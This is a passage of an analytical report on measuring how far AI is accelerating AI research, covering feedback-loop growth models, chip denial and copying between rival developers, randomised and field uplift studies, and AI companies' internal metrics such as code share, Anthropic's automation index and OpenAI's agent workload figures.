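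*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adapts the reproduction number from epidemiology to compare the strength of the feedback from AI improvements into further AI development with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. The number can pass 1 before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can be rapid even when the number is below 1, for example because companies are buying more chips. So neither a jump in the pace of progress nor a high benchmark score would show that the feedback has become self-amplifying.

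### Putting numbers on the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues attempt to measure the whole loop. With a fixed stock of chips, they find that AI progress accelerates by itself if the product of three factors is greater than 1:

1. The return to research, which is the r of the simple model.
2. The response of research effort to AI ability, or how much more research gets done when models improve.
3. The response of AI ability to software efficiency, or how much models improve when developers need less computing power for a given result.

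For the first factor, they divide the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. They take both to have roughly tripled each year, so r is 1. For the third factor, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its historical relationship with computing power implies that tripling efficiency adds about seven points. With r at 1, those seven points would have to triple research effort to keep the acceleration going, which means roughly 15 per cent more research for each point.

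There is almost no direct evidence on the second factor, so Cunningham and colleagues compare two models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9 per cent a point, well short of the 15 per cent threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain. The true figure is probably lower still, because people tend to overstate such gains and because research needs chips as well as people's time.

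They conclude that feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be getting stronger. The first half of that conclusion depends heavily on r. Some estimates put the improvement in AI software at tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled each year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent a point, which is below their estimate of the actual return. Faster growth in effort would lower r again, and effort may well be growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

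An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If, for example, the first eight points had brought no gain and the last eight had brought all of it, the recent return would be about 19 per cent a point. A company could therefore be past the threshold while its two-year average was still well below it. The method for estimating r has a similar weakness. It assumes that software improves at a steady rate, so it would become unreliable just as an acceleration began.

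Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, writing for METR, describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They list several ways an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data, training chips and experiments, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their wider model also allows for the possibility that AI progress accelerates only on tasks that are easy to check, such as optimising code, while abilities that matter more to the economy improve at the old rate. A government that saw the threshold passed would still need to find out which abilities were accelerating.

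### A follower six months behind

All of these models describe either one developer or the whole field, so we have to add a second developer to study a lead. Suppose the follower has the same chips and methods as the leader and reaches every level of ability six months later. Automation makes the leader four times as fast, and six months later the follower reaches the same level and speeds up by the same amount. The table shows progress in years at the old pace, starting from the leader's level when it speeds up.

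| Months after the leader speeds up | Leader's position | Follower's position | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The follower stays six months behind. But six months now bring as much progress as two years did before, so the gap between the two sides' systems is four times as large. Ord gives this as one reason why automated research makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The lead does not reinforce itself, however, because the follower still reaches each level six months after the leader. To make the larger gap a lasting advantage, the leader would have to do something within those six months that the follower could not later undo.

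### How chips and copying change the lead

Taking chips away from the follower breaks the symmetry. Automated researchers and their experiments both run on chips, so research effort depends on the number of chips as well as the software. If λ is 0.5, a follower with a quarter of the leader's chips improves half as fast from the same level of software.

Suppose this follower only doubles its old pace at month 6, when it would otherwise have quadrupled it. A year later, the gap has grown from two years of old-pace progress to four. The follower will need two more years to reach the leader's current position, so its lag has grown from six months to two years. While people do most of the research, a country with plenty of good researchers may be able to make up for some of its missing chips. Automation makes this harder, since the extra researchers would be AI systems that need chips to run.

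This is the strongest support that the growth models give to denial, but stopping a rival's chip imports holds the rival back most before its own feedback becomes self-sustaining, when the evidence for acting is weakest. A follower with weaker feedback would slow down once its stock of chips stopped growing. A follower that had already reached self-sustaining acceleration with the chips it owned would keep accelerating without imports, though it would fall behind a leader whose stock was still growing.

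Copying can cancel much of the effect. Suppose the leader makes four years of old-pace progress each year and the follower's own research goes half as fast. The follower also copies an amount equal to the current gap each year. At a gap of two years of old-pace progress, it gains two years from its own work and two from copying, which matches the leader's four. It stays six months behind despite the chip controls, since the leader takes six months to make two years of old-pace progress. If the leader halves the copying, the gap widens to four years, where copying again supplies the missing two, and the lag settles at 12 months. The Institute for Progress described a similar balance when it estimated that distillation had cut a likely 13-month American lead by about half.

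In this simple case, the lag in years is (1 − f)/k, where f is the pace of the follower's own research as a fraction of the leader's and k is the fraction of the gap that it copies each year. The lag therefore doesn't depend on the leader's absolute pace. If automation doubled the speed of research on both sides and left f and k unchanged, the gap in ability would double but the follower would still be the same number of months behind. So even with a perfect measure of automation at the leading companies, a government could not tell whether their lead in months was growing unless it also knew how fast the rival was progressing by itself and how much it was copying.

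The lead becomes self-reinforcing if being ahead reduces f or k. Money could reduce f. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and so for better models. A leader with larger sales could outspend the follower every year, and denial would stop the follower from spending its own revenue on the best chips. Secrecy could reduce k if the leader kept its strongest models for its own research. But copying might get easier, because a follower's own AI could help it work out how the leader's systems were built.

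Open models limit how far behind a follower can fall. Anyone can download a model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that training produces), so a country that did no research would trail the leader by no more than the best open model does. That lag can be short. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less computing power for training.

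If Chinese companies such as DeepSeek make the best open models, however, those models can help other countries keep up but cannot take China beyond what its own companies have achieved. Toner and colleagues warn that faster research could widen the gap between the best public systems and those inside the companies, so the lag between public releases may also understate the lead. A country with few chips could also run only a few copies of a downloaded model as AI researchers.

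Published papers and researchers who change jobs spread ideas without spreading models. How much the follower gains depends on whether the ideas work at its scale. Suppose the leader has 16 times the follower's computing power, and the follower learns all of the leader's algorithms. If algorithms help equally at every scale, the leader's remaining advantage is 16-fold, all of it from chips. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which an algorithm is useful only up to the amount of computing power available to exploit it. In that case, the follower can use only a sixteenth of what it has learned, so the leader's advantage is 256-fold (16 times 16).

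Research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues suggests that the truth lies between the two, since past algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large training runs. This would make chip denial more effective, because it would reduce the value of the ideas a rival picked up as well as the experiments it could run. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. A country that expected a long chip shortage would have good reason to look for algorithms that suit small runs, and denial would be less effective if it found them.

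## Uplift studies: experiments and field data on how much AI speeds people up

The growth models depend on how much more research gets done when AI improves, which nobody has measured well. Uplift studies come closest. Most of them cover software developers, not AI researchers, and their results range from a 19 per cent slowdown to a doubling of output. Improvements in AI explain some of that range, and much of the rest comes from differences in what each study counted and whom it compared.

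### Why random assignment matters

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can give a misleading estimate of how much AI speeds people up, because the two groups usually differ in other ways. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, found that the first developers to take up AI at one software company had already been producing far more than their colleagues, so a simple comparison would have overstated AI's effect. Comparing tasks done with and without AI has a similar problem, because people tend to use AI on the tasks that suit it.

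Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing at random who may use AI, or on which tasks. The two groups should then be alike on average in everything else, so any difference in results comes from AI or from chance. This works only if people accept the assignment, and the more useful AI becomes, the fewer people will agree to work without it.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of AI's effect on developer speed, run for METR. The trial recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because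 the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, splitting work into smaller pieces or producing longer code with AI could not inflate the measured speedup.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each, and reported their own times while recording their screens. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards still believed that it had cut it by 20 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning overestimated the savings even more, forecasting 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

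Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, and they already knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how they worked. It was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. Screen recordings showed them spending a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its work.

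The slowdown result is now dated. It came from early-2025 models in a setting that favoured the humans, and Becker and colleagues warned that AI might still help a lot with new projects or unfamiliar code. The gap between felt and measured speed matters more today. These developers had just spent weeks doing similar tasks with and without AI, and they were still wrong about whether it helped. Their error is a good reason to distrust AI company staff's estimates of their own speed, though a trial of 16 people is too small to show how far to lower those estimates.

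Even accurate reports of speedup can also overstate how much more valuable people's work has become. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. A researcher who uses AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of two days has worked much faster, but might not have built the dashboard at all without AI.

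Even the value estimates may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR found public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how the 2025 trial had turned out.

### The follow-up, and people who refused to work without AI

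METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial (METR 2026). By February 2026 it had data on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new recruits took 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

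METR believes the true speedup is probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of surveyed developers said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

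For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for three of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 15 of the 100 hours. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the trial will measure no saving.

Randomisation also could not correct for problems that arose after tasks were assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others set an agent to work and did something unrelated while they waited, so they struggled to report how long the first task had taken.

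This bias is especially harmful for a trigger because it could delay it. As AI becomes more useful, more people refuse to work without it, and the measured speedup falls further below the real one. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tested how much selection might matter by reanalysing the data with assumptions that deliberately favoured high speedups, and estimated a speedup of about 20 per cent. However, a reanalysis cannot recover data on tasks that developers never submitted.

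METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence of how much the speedup had grown, and began changing the study's design. It considered running shorter experiments, paying participants more, and giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop developers holding back tasks, but give them more reason to refuse to take part. METR's *Notes*, a running log of its research updates, listed no newer randomised productivity trial by mid-November 2026. The more recent evidence comes from field data on people who chose for themselves whether to use AI.

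### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for approval, and merging adds it to the main code. The company did not limit developers' spending on AI tools. A study by He and colleagues uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

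The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they began using it with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level.

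Two other methods compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, and gave average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. He and his colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use, because they count the steep rise of early 2026 as an effect of the date rather than of AI. The size of the effect is therefore much less certain than its direction.

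Developers' output rose only about 12 per cent when they first started using AI. By the ninth month, it had roughly doubled from its old level, according to a less strict version of the analysis. A trial lasting a few weeks could miss most of such a gain. But productive developers may use AI more, so practice may not have caused all of the later increase.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers do not seem to have met the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Output rose by 44 per cent in projects started since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, where the gain was not statistically significant. This fits METR's earlier finding that AI slowed developers down on mature projects. In an AI company, code for a one-off experiment probably resembles the newer projects, while the software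 that manages large training runs may be more like the older ones.

Human reviewers soon could not keep up with the extra code. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, though slower damage might not show up in that figure.

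It is less clear whether AI developers have the same problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. The rate of human review was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of AI use than for other pull requests. The gap disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor.

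### Why gains shrink between code and finished product

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each new AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI in ways the data didn't capture. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

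| What the developer produces | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains at each stage. Someone still has to review the code, merge it with other people's and prepare it for release. As in Amdahl's law, the slow steps limit the overall speedup. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, which means more of one does very little to replace the other.

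Suppose AI-written code and human effort matter equally at one stage, and human effort stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.25, doubling the code raises that stage's output by about 21 per cent, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent. If that output feeds a second stage of the same kind, the gain from doubling the code shrinks to about 9 per cent.

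Some of the extra output may also have been worth little. More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The apps may have been poor, or users may have needed longer to find them.

The study did not randomly assign tools, and developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would inflate the estimated gain. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Such a bias also would not easily explain why the gain shrinks so steadily from one stage to the next.

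In AI research, the equivalent of a release is a finding good enough to change the next big training run. A company doesn't need customers to discover its findings, so it may avoid some of the losses that app makers face. But it needs chips to test its ideas and people to decide which results to believe. The 30 per cent figure therefore doesn't apply directly to AI companies, though it does show that a government could go badly wrong by counting code.

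### The missing trial of AI researchers

There appears to be no published controlled trial of researchers inside a frontier AI company, though companies may have run some privately. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes randomised comparisons of humans and AI among its metrics, but warns that they take significantly more effort than capability tests or staff surveys.

Without a trial, estimates for AI researchers depend on inference. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic model implies that their total output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This result hardly changes if code is easier or harder to substitute for other work, but it does depend on whether a line of code is worth as much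 as before. METR's 2025 trial suggested that developers with AI might write about 1.8 times as much code for similar work. Adjusting for that lowers the estimate to about two. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree.

The GitHub data are another reason for caution. Lines of code rose 17-fold, which the same square-root rule would convert into a fourfold increase in output, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Although releases are an imperfect measure of what a developer achieves, the gap is large enough to matter.

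Making researchers more productive also doesn't speed up AI progress by the same amount. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which companies with a fixed amount of computing power would need researchers to become 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research and development. A trigger set at "twofold uplift" would mean very different things depending on which of these quantities it referred to.

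The choice of method could matter as much as the choice of threshold. Suppose a government had set a threshold of 1.5 times normal output per person and applied it to the company that He and colleagues studied. For the same developers, the raw figure of 2.09 would have been well above the threshold, their main estimate of 1.46 just below it, and the lowest estimate of 1.14 far below it. Existing uplift studies are good evidence that AI now helps people write more software, but they are too far removed from AI research, and too sensitive to method, to trigger a denial policy by themselves.

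### A trial that companies could run

A better trial would compare a new AI model with the previous one, so that no one had to give up AI. When a company has a new model ready for internal use, it could give the model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams for two or three months, while the others kept the previous one. Every team would keep the same computing budget. Before the teams were assigned, each would write down the questions it hoped to answer. At the end, senior researchers who did not know which team had which model would judge how valuable the results were. An outside evaluator would assign the teams and hold the data, so that the company could not drop an inconvenient result.

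The trial would need many teams. Suppose 80 take part and, after allowing for past performance, luck typically raises or lowers a team's results by a factor of about 1.6. One round would then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 37 per cent gain. If the company repeated the draw for four new models, it could use the combined data to detect an average gain of about 17 per cent per model.

That might be precise enough to test the growth models. On Cunningham and colleagues' central assumptions, a model that scored 3.5 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research effort by about 73 per cent for acceleration to sustain itself. A single round would probably be enough to detect a gain that large. If software were improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold would fall to about 30 per cent, and the company would need to combine several rounds to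 detect it.

Teams would share code and ideas, which would make the gain look smaller than it was, and a few months might be too short for people to learn to use the new model well. The design also measures only the gain from one model to the next. To estimate the total gain from AI, the company could also take away some people's AI access for a month, with a known probability, as METR has suggested for its own surveys. Employees would probably be easier to keep in such a trial than volunteers, because participating would be part of their job.

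The biggest obstacle is commercial, because a company that believes its new model makes researchers much faster will not want to withhold it from half of them. The company would lose less by withholding it if chips to run the model were scarce at first, since some teams would have to wait anyway.

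## Company records and staff surveys: code share, delegated work and reported speed

No trial of AI researchers has been published, so outsiders depend heavily on what AI companies report about their own staff. Unlike most uplift studies, these reports cover the people who build AI. But one company's figures for the same few months can differ by a factor of more than 20, because one figure counts code and another is a judgement of how fast research is going.

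### Code share

Code share is the percentage of a company's code that AI wrote. At Google it was 25 per cent in October 2024 and 50 per cent by the autumn of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Cloud Next ‘26* that 75 per cent of all new code at Google was AI-generated and approved by engineers. The figure therefore covers products such as search and maps as well as AI research.

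Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a narrower measure, the share of the company's merged code that Claude wrote. That share was more than 80 per cent in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

Some press reports, including one from The Decoder, put the share above 90 per cent. According to a footnote on Anthropic's page, that figure is an estimate by the company's leaders that includes scripts and experimental code, while the lower one covers only lines merged into production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The lower figure is probably an underestimate, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from ordinary software that generates code automatically. The wider count may be more relevant to research, since the script for a one-off experiment may never reach production.

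In the autumn, Anthropic reported in its filing for a stock market listing that Claude made more than 90 per cent of "contributions" to the company's code in September. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing does not define a contribution, which might be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The filing also leaves unclear how much of the code went into use without human editing. The apparent rise from 80 to 90 per cent since May could be real or could come from a different way of counting.

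Code share can approach 100 per cent while the pace of research barely changes. Suppose a researcher spends eight hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and the rest planning experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. AI then takes over all the coding, but the researcher spends six hours describing what the code should do and checking it. Code share has risen from zero to 100 per cent, but the researcher saves only two hours a week, enough to work about 5 per cent faster. If the team was already waiting for chips, its experiments will not finish sooner.

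The share can also rise when people hand over none of their work. If someone keeps writing 100 lines a day while agents add another 900, the agents' share of the code is 90 per cent. It is hard to work back from the share to human effort, as in the case of Anthropic's filing, which also put the code contributed per engineer at more than 45 times its 2024 level. If an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024, that would be more than 4,500 now. If Claude wrote 90 per cent of those, the remainder could be over 450 lines, more than four times the engineer's entire earlier output. Engineers are unlikely to be typing that much, so either Claude's share is well above 90 per cent or other software generates a good deal of the rest.

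Code share also has little room to rise once it is near 100 per cent. If AI went from writing single functions to running whole projects, code share might change by a few points or not at all. It is probably no longer much use as a warning about Anthropic, but it could still be useful for a company that had only recently begun to use agents.

### Output per engineer

The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of suggesting it for people to paste, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic put it at eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. For the third quarter, the company reported more than 45 times, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

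Research does not seem to have sped up nearly as much. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic, in its August 2026 Risk Report, judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR worked with Anthropic from August to October and had access to unpublished results. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reported that METR used the company's own benchmark index to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier pace (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was roughly double the earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

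Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Under Kwa's square-root rule, the eightfold rise implies a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output, and a 45-fold rise would imply a 6.7-fold gain. That would mean output per researcher more than doubled in one quarter, which is hard to believe. More likely, the average line of code came to represent less work, or the company changed what it counted. The earlier figure was for merged code, whereas the filing refers to code "contributed".

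Junior staff fell from 27 per cent of Anthropic's technical hires in January 2025 to 9 per cent in June 2026, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a report on the company's own study of its workforce. More experienced engineers might well produce more than junior ones, with or without AI. Managers also doubled the number of code changes they made, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. If a company counts managers' code but divides only by the number of engineers, output per engineer rises even if no engineer produces more. These changes could explain only a little of a 45-fold rise, but they could matter a lot for a trigger set at 1.5 or 2 times.

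Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic cites the fixes as work that would not have happened without AI, so they did not save the company four years of labour. They made its software more reliable, which is valuable but may do little to speed up research.

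OpenAI also tracks experiments, which are closer to research than lines of code. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. The company's computing power had also grown significantly, so the increase may be due as much to that growth as to agents. The count also doesn't measure how informative the experiments were. When an agent can set up an experiment in minutes, researchers will probably run some that they would previously have thought not worth the trouble.

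### Staff polls

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from across its research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only projects that respondents would have worked on anyway, which sensibly excluded the sort of extra work that inflates counts of code.

Respondents still had to imagine working without AI, which some had seldom done recently. One Anthropic employee said they had not personally written any code for about five months. Developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect even though they had just worked both with and without it. Citing METR's research, Anthropic said it expected the true gain in March to be somewhat lower than the poll suggested.

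METR has also reviewed Anthropic's surveys of how staff use its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommends reframing the questions, surveying more people and offering finer response options. Coarse options can distort a median. For example, if the choices were two, four and eight times, people who thought the figure was three or five might all choose four.

Less formal polls have produced higher numbers. Diario Popular reported that some Anthropic employees estimated on the company's Slack in October that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Those were the highest answers, not the median, and METR estimated the pace of improvement that month at 1.9 times.

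Errors of this size could reverse a conclusion about the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues used a fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's engineers, spread over 16 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, to estimate that each point brought 9 per cent more research. That is below their threshold of about 15 per cent. If the true gain was twofold, the estimate would fall to about 4 per cent, but if it was twelvefold, the estimate would rise to about 17 per cent and the company would already have been past the threshold.

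If the median answer in March was right, Greenblatt's rough formula implies that Anthropic's research should have been going a little more than twice as fast. Five months later, the company did not think it was going that fast. Either the true gain was smaller than the staff believed, or shortages of chips and other bottlenecks offset more of it than the formula implies.

### Anthropic's index of research automation

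In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). The table, based on Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, shows where the work stood in August.

| Level | What AI does | Share of the work |
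|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Finds a problem, decides what to do about it, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without a person | None |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Does less than this, or nothing | Less than 10% |

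Anthropic had its own Claude models rate how much of the work Claude had done, using internal records such as Slack messages and other documents. Self-rating does not necessarily bias the result upwards, but work that left little written trace would be hard to rate. If people outside the company independently rated a sample of the tasks, their ratings would show how far to trust the models' judgement.

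The share at AL4 had been under 1 per cent in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March, so the length of the period is slightly uncertain. The trend could not continue for long, because a share that rises from 1 to 26 per cent in six months is doubling roughly every five and a half weeks and would pass 100 per cent within three more months.

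The steep rise may also partly reflect where the scale sets its thresholds. Suppose Claude did 45 per cent of the work in a certain kind of task in February and 55 per cent in August. The rating could move from AL3 to AL4 because Claude was now doing most of the work, although people's share had fallen by only ten percentage points. If many kinds of task crossed the threshold in the same few months, the index would jump. It could then level off even if Claude kept improving at the same rate.

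As with code share, new work can raise the index without anyone handing existing work to AI. Suppose AI leads one of a company's 100 tasks. The company then adds 34 small tasks that were never worth a person's time, and AI leads all of them. AI now leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26 per cent, but people still lead the same 99 tasks as before. The choice of unit can matter just as much. If AI leads 26 of 100 tasks, and those would take a person one hour each while the other 74 would take ten hours each, AI leads 26 per cent of the tasks but only about 3 per cent of the work measured in hours.

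Even if we take the 26 per cent figure at face value, the index doesn't show how much faster research has become. Suppose AL4 work now takes people a tenth of the time it used to, and work below AL3 takes as long as before. The same staff can do about 1.6 times as much if AL3 work takes 80 per cent of its old time, and about 2.6 times as much if it takes 40 per cent. The difference comes entirely from AL3, the collaborative middle of the scale, which received far less attention than the headline figure.

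The zero at AL5 is probably the most reliable number in the index, because a task is ruled out of AL5 if a person takes part in any step. Choosing between AL3 and AL4 requires the rater to judge how much of a task counts as "most". A few percentage points at AL5 would therefore be stronger evidence of a change in kind than another ten points at AL4. But that evidence might come too late for a government that wanted to act before AI research could proceed without people.

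Anthropic separately tracks how often delegated coding work succeeds. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer is not sure what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judges each session and counts it as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The rate could understate progress if staff set harder problems as the models improve, or overstate it if staff learn which problems to keep for themselves.

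### OpenAI's research intern and the workload of its agents

OpenAI based its September 2026 claim to have built an automated research intern on its own measurements. Its definition of such an intern includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much help the system may receive. A government therefore could not test the claim using the definition alone.

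According to OpenAI's own data, over the previous six months people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If interventions are equally likely at every stage of a task and half of all six-hour tasks need none, only about 6 per cent of tasks lasting three working days (24 hours) would need none. A system that needed this much help would still fit the definition, since interns work under direction, but a company could not rely on it to work alone for three days.

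An AI classifier labeled which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with uncertain outcomes. The success rates therefore describe work that is fairly easy to check and omit the ambiguous results that AI systems handle less well.

OpenAI also compares agents' running time with human working time. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every day of human labour. That is about 25 hours of agent time per human workday, or roughly one agent running day and night for each member of the organisation. Jungco (2026) observed in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that the figure may sound like three additional researchers for each person.

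Running time measures effort rather than results. An agent that spends all night on a failed approach adds as much to the total as one that spends all night on a successful one. If OpenAI introduced a model that did the same jobs in half the time, the figure would fall from 3.1 to about 1.6, even though its research had become easier to automate. Similarly, Anthropic counted about 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August, but that count does not measure how much they achieved.

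At Anthropic, agents' total working hours passed those of human staff in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees, according to Business Today. But agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to answer a question, make a decision or approve something, so doubling the number of agents may only lengthen the queue of requests. In some teams, reading everything that the interactive sessions produced could take more than half the working week.

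Setting up, directing and checking AI systems accounted for 10 per cent of Anthropic's interactive sessions in autumn 2025 and 22 per cent in spring 2026. A measure that counted every session as research would include this supervisory overhead as output.

The value of the AI that staff use is another measure of agents' workload. In mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, the median would exceed $150,000 a year. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure, so the figures do not isolate those who design experiments.

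Willison (2026) reads OpenAI's chart as showing that median spending rose from about $150 a day in June to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a higher price might explain part of the jump, because a model that costs twice as much to use doubles the recorded spending even if researchers give it the same work.

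OpenAI does not compare this spending with its payroll, but Anthropic makes that comparison for its whole company. Business Standard reported that the value of Anthropic's internal Claude use, at the prices customers pay, first exceeded its monthly personnel costs in April 2026. Customer prices are not what it costs Anthropic to run the model, and the personnel costs leave out pay in company stock. The comparison shows that Anthropic now uses AI on a very large scale, but not that AI does as much useful work as its staff.

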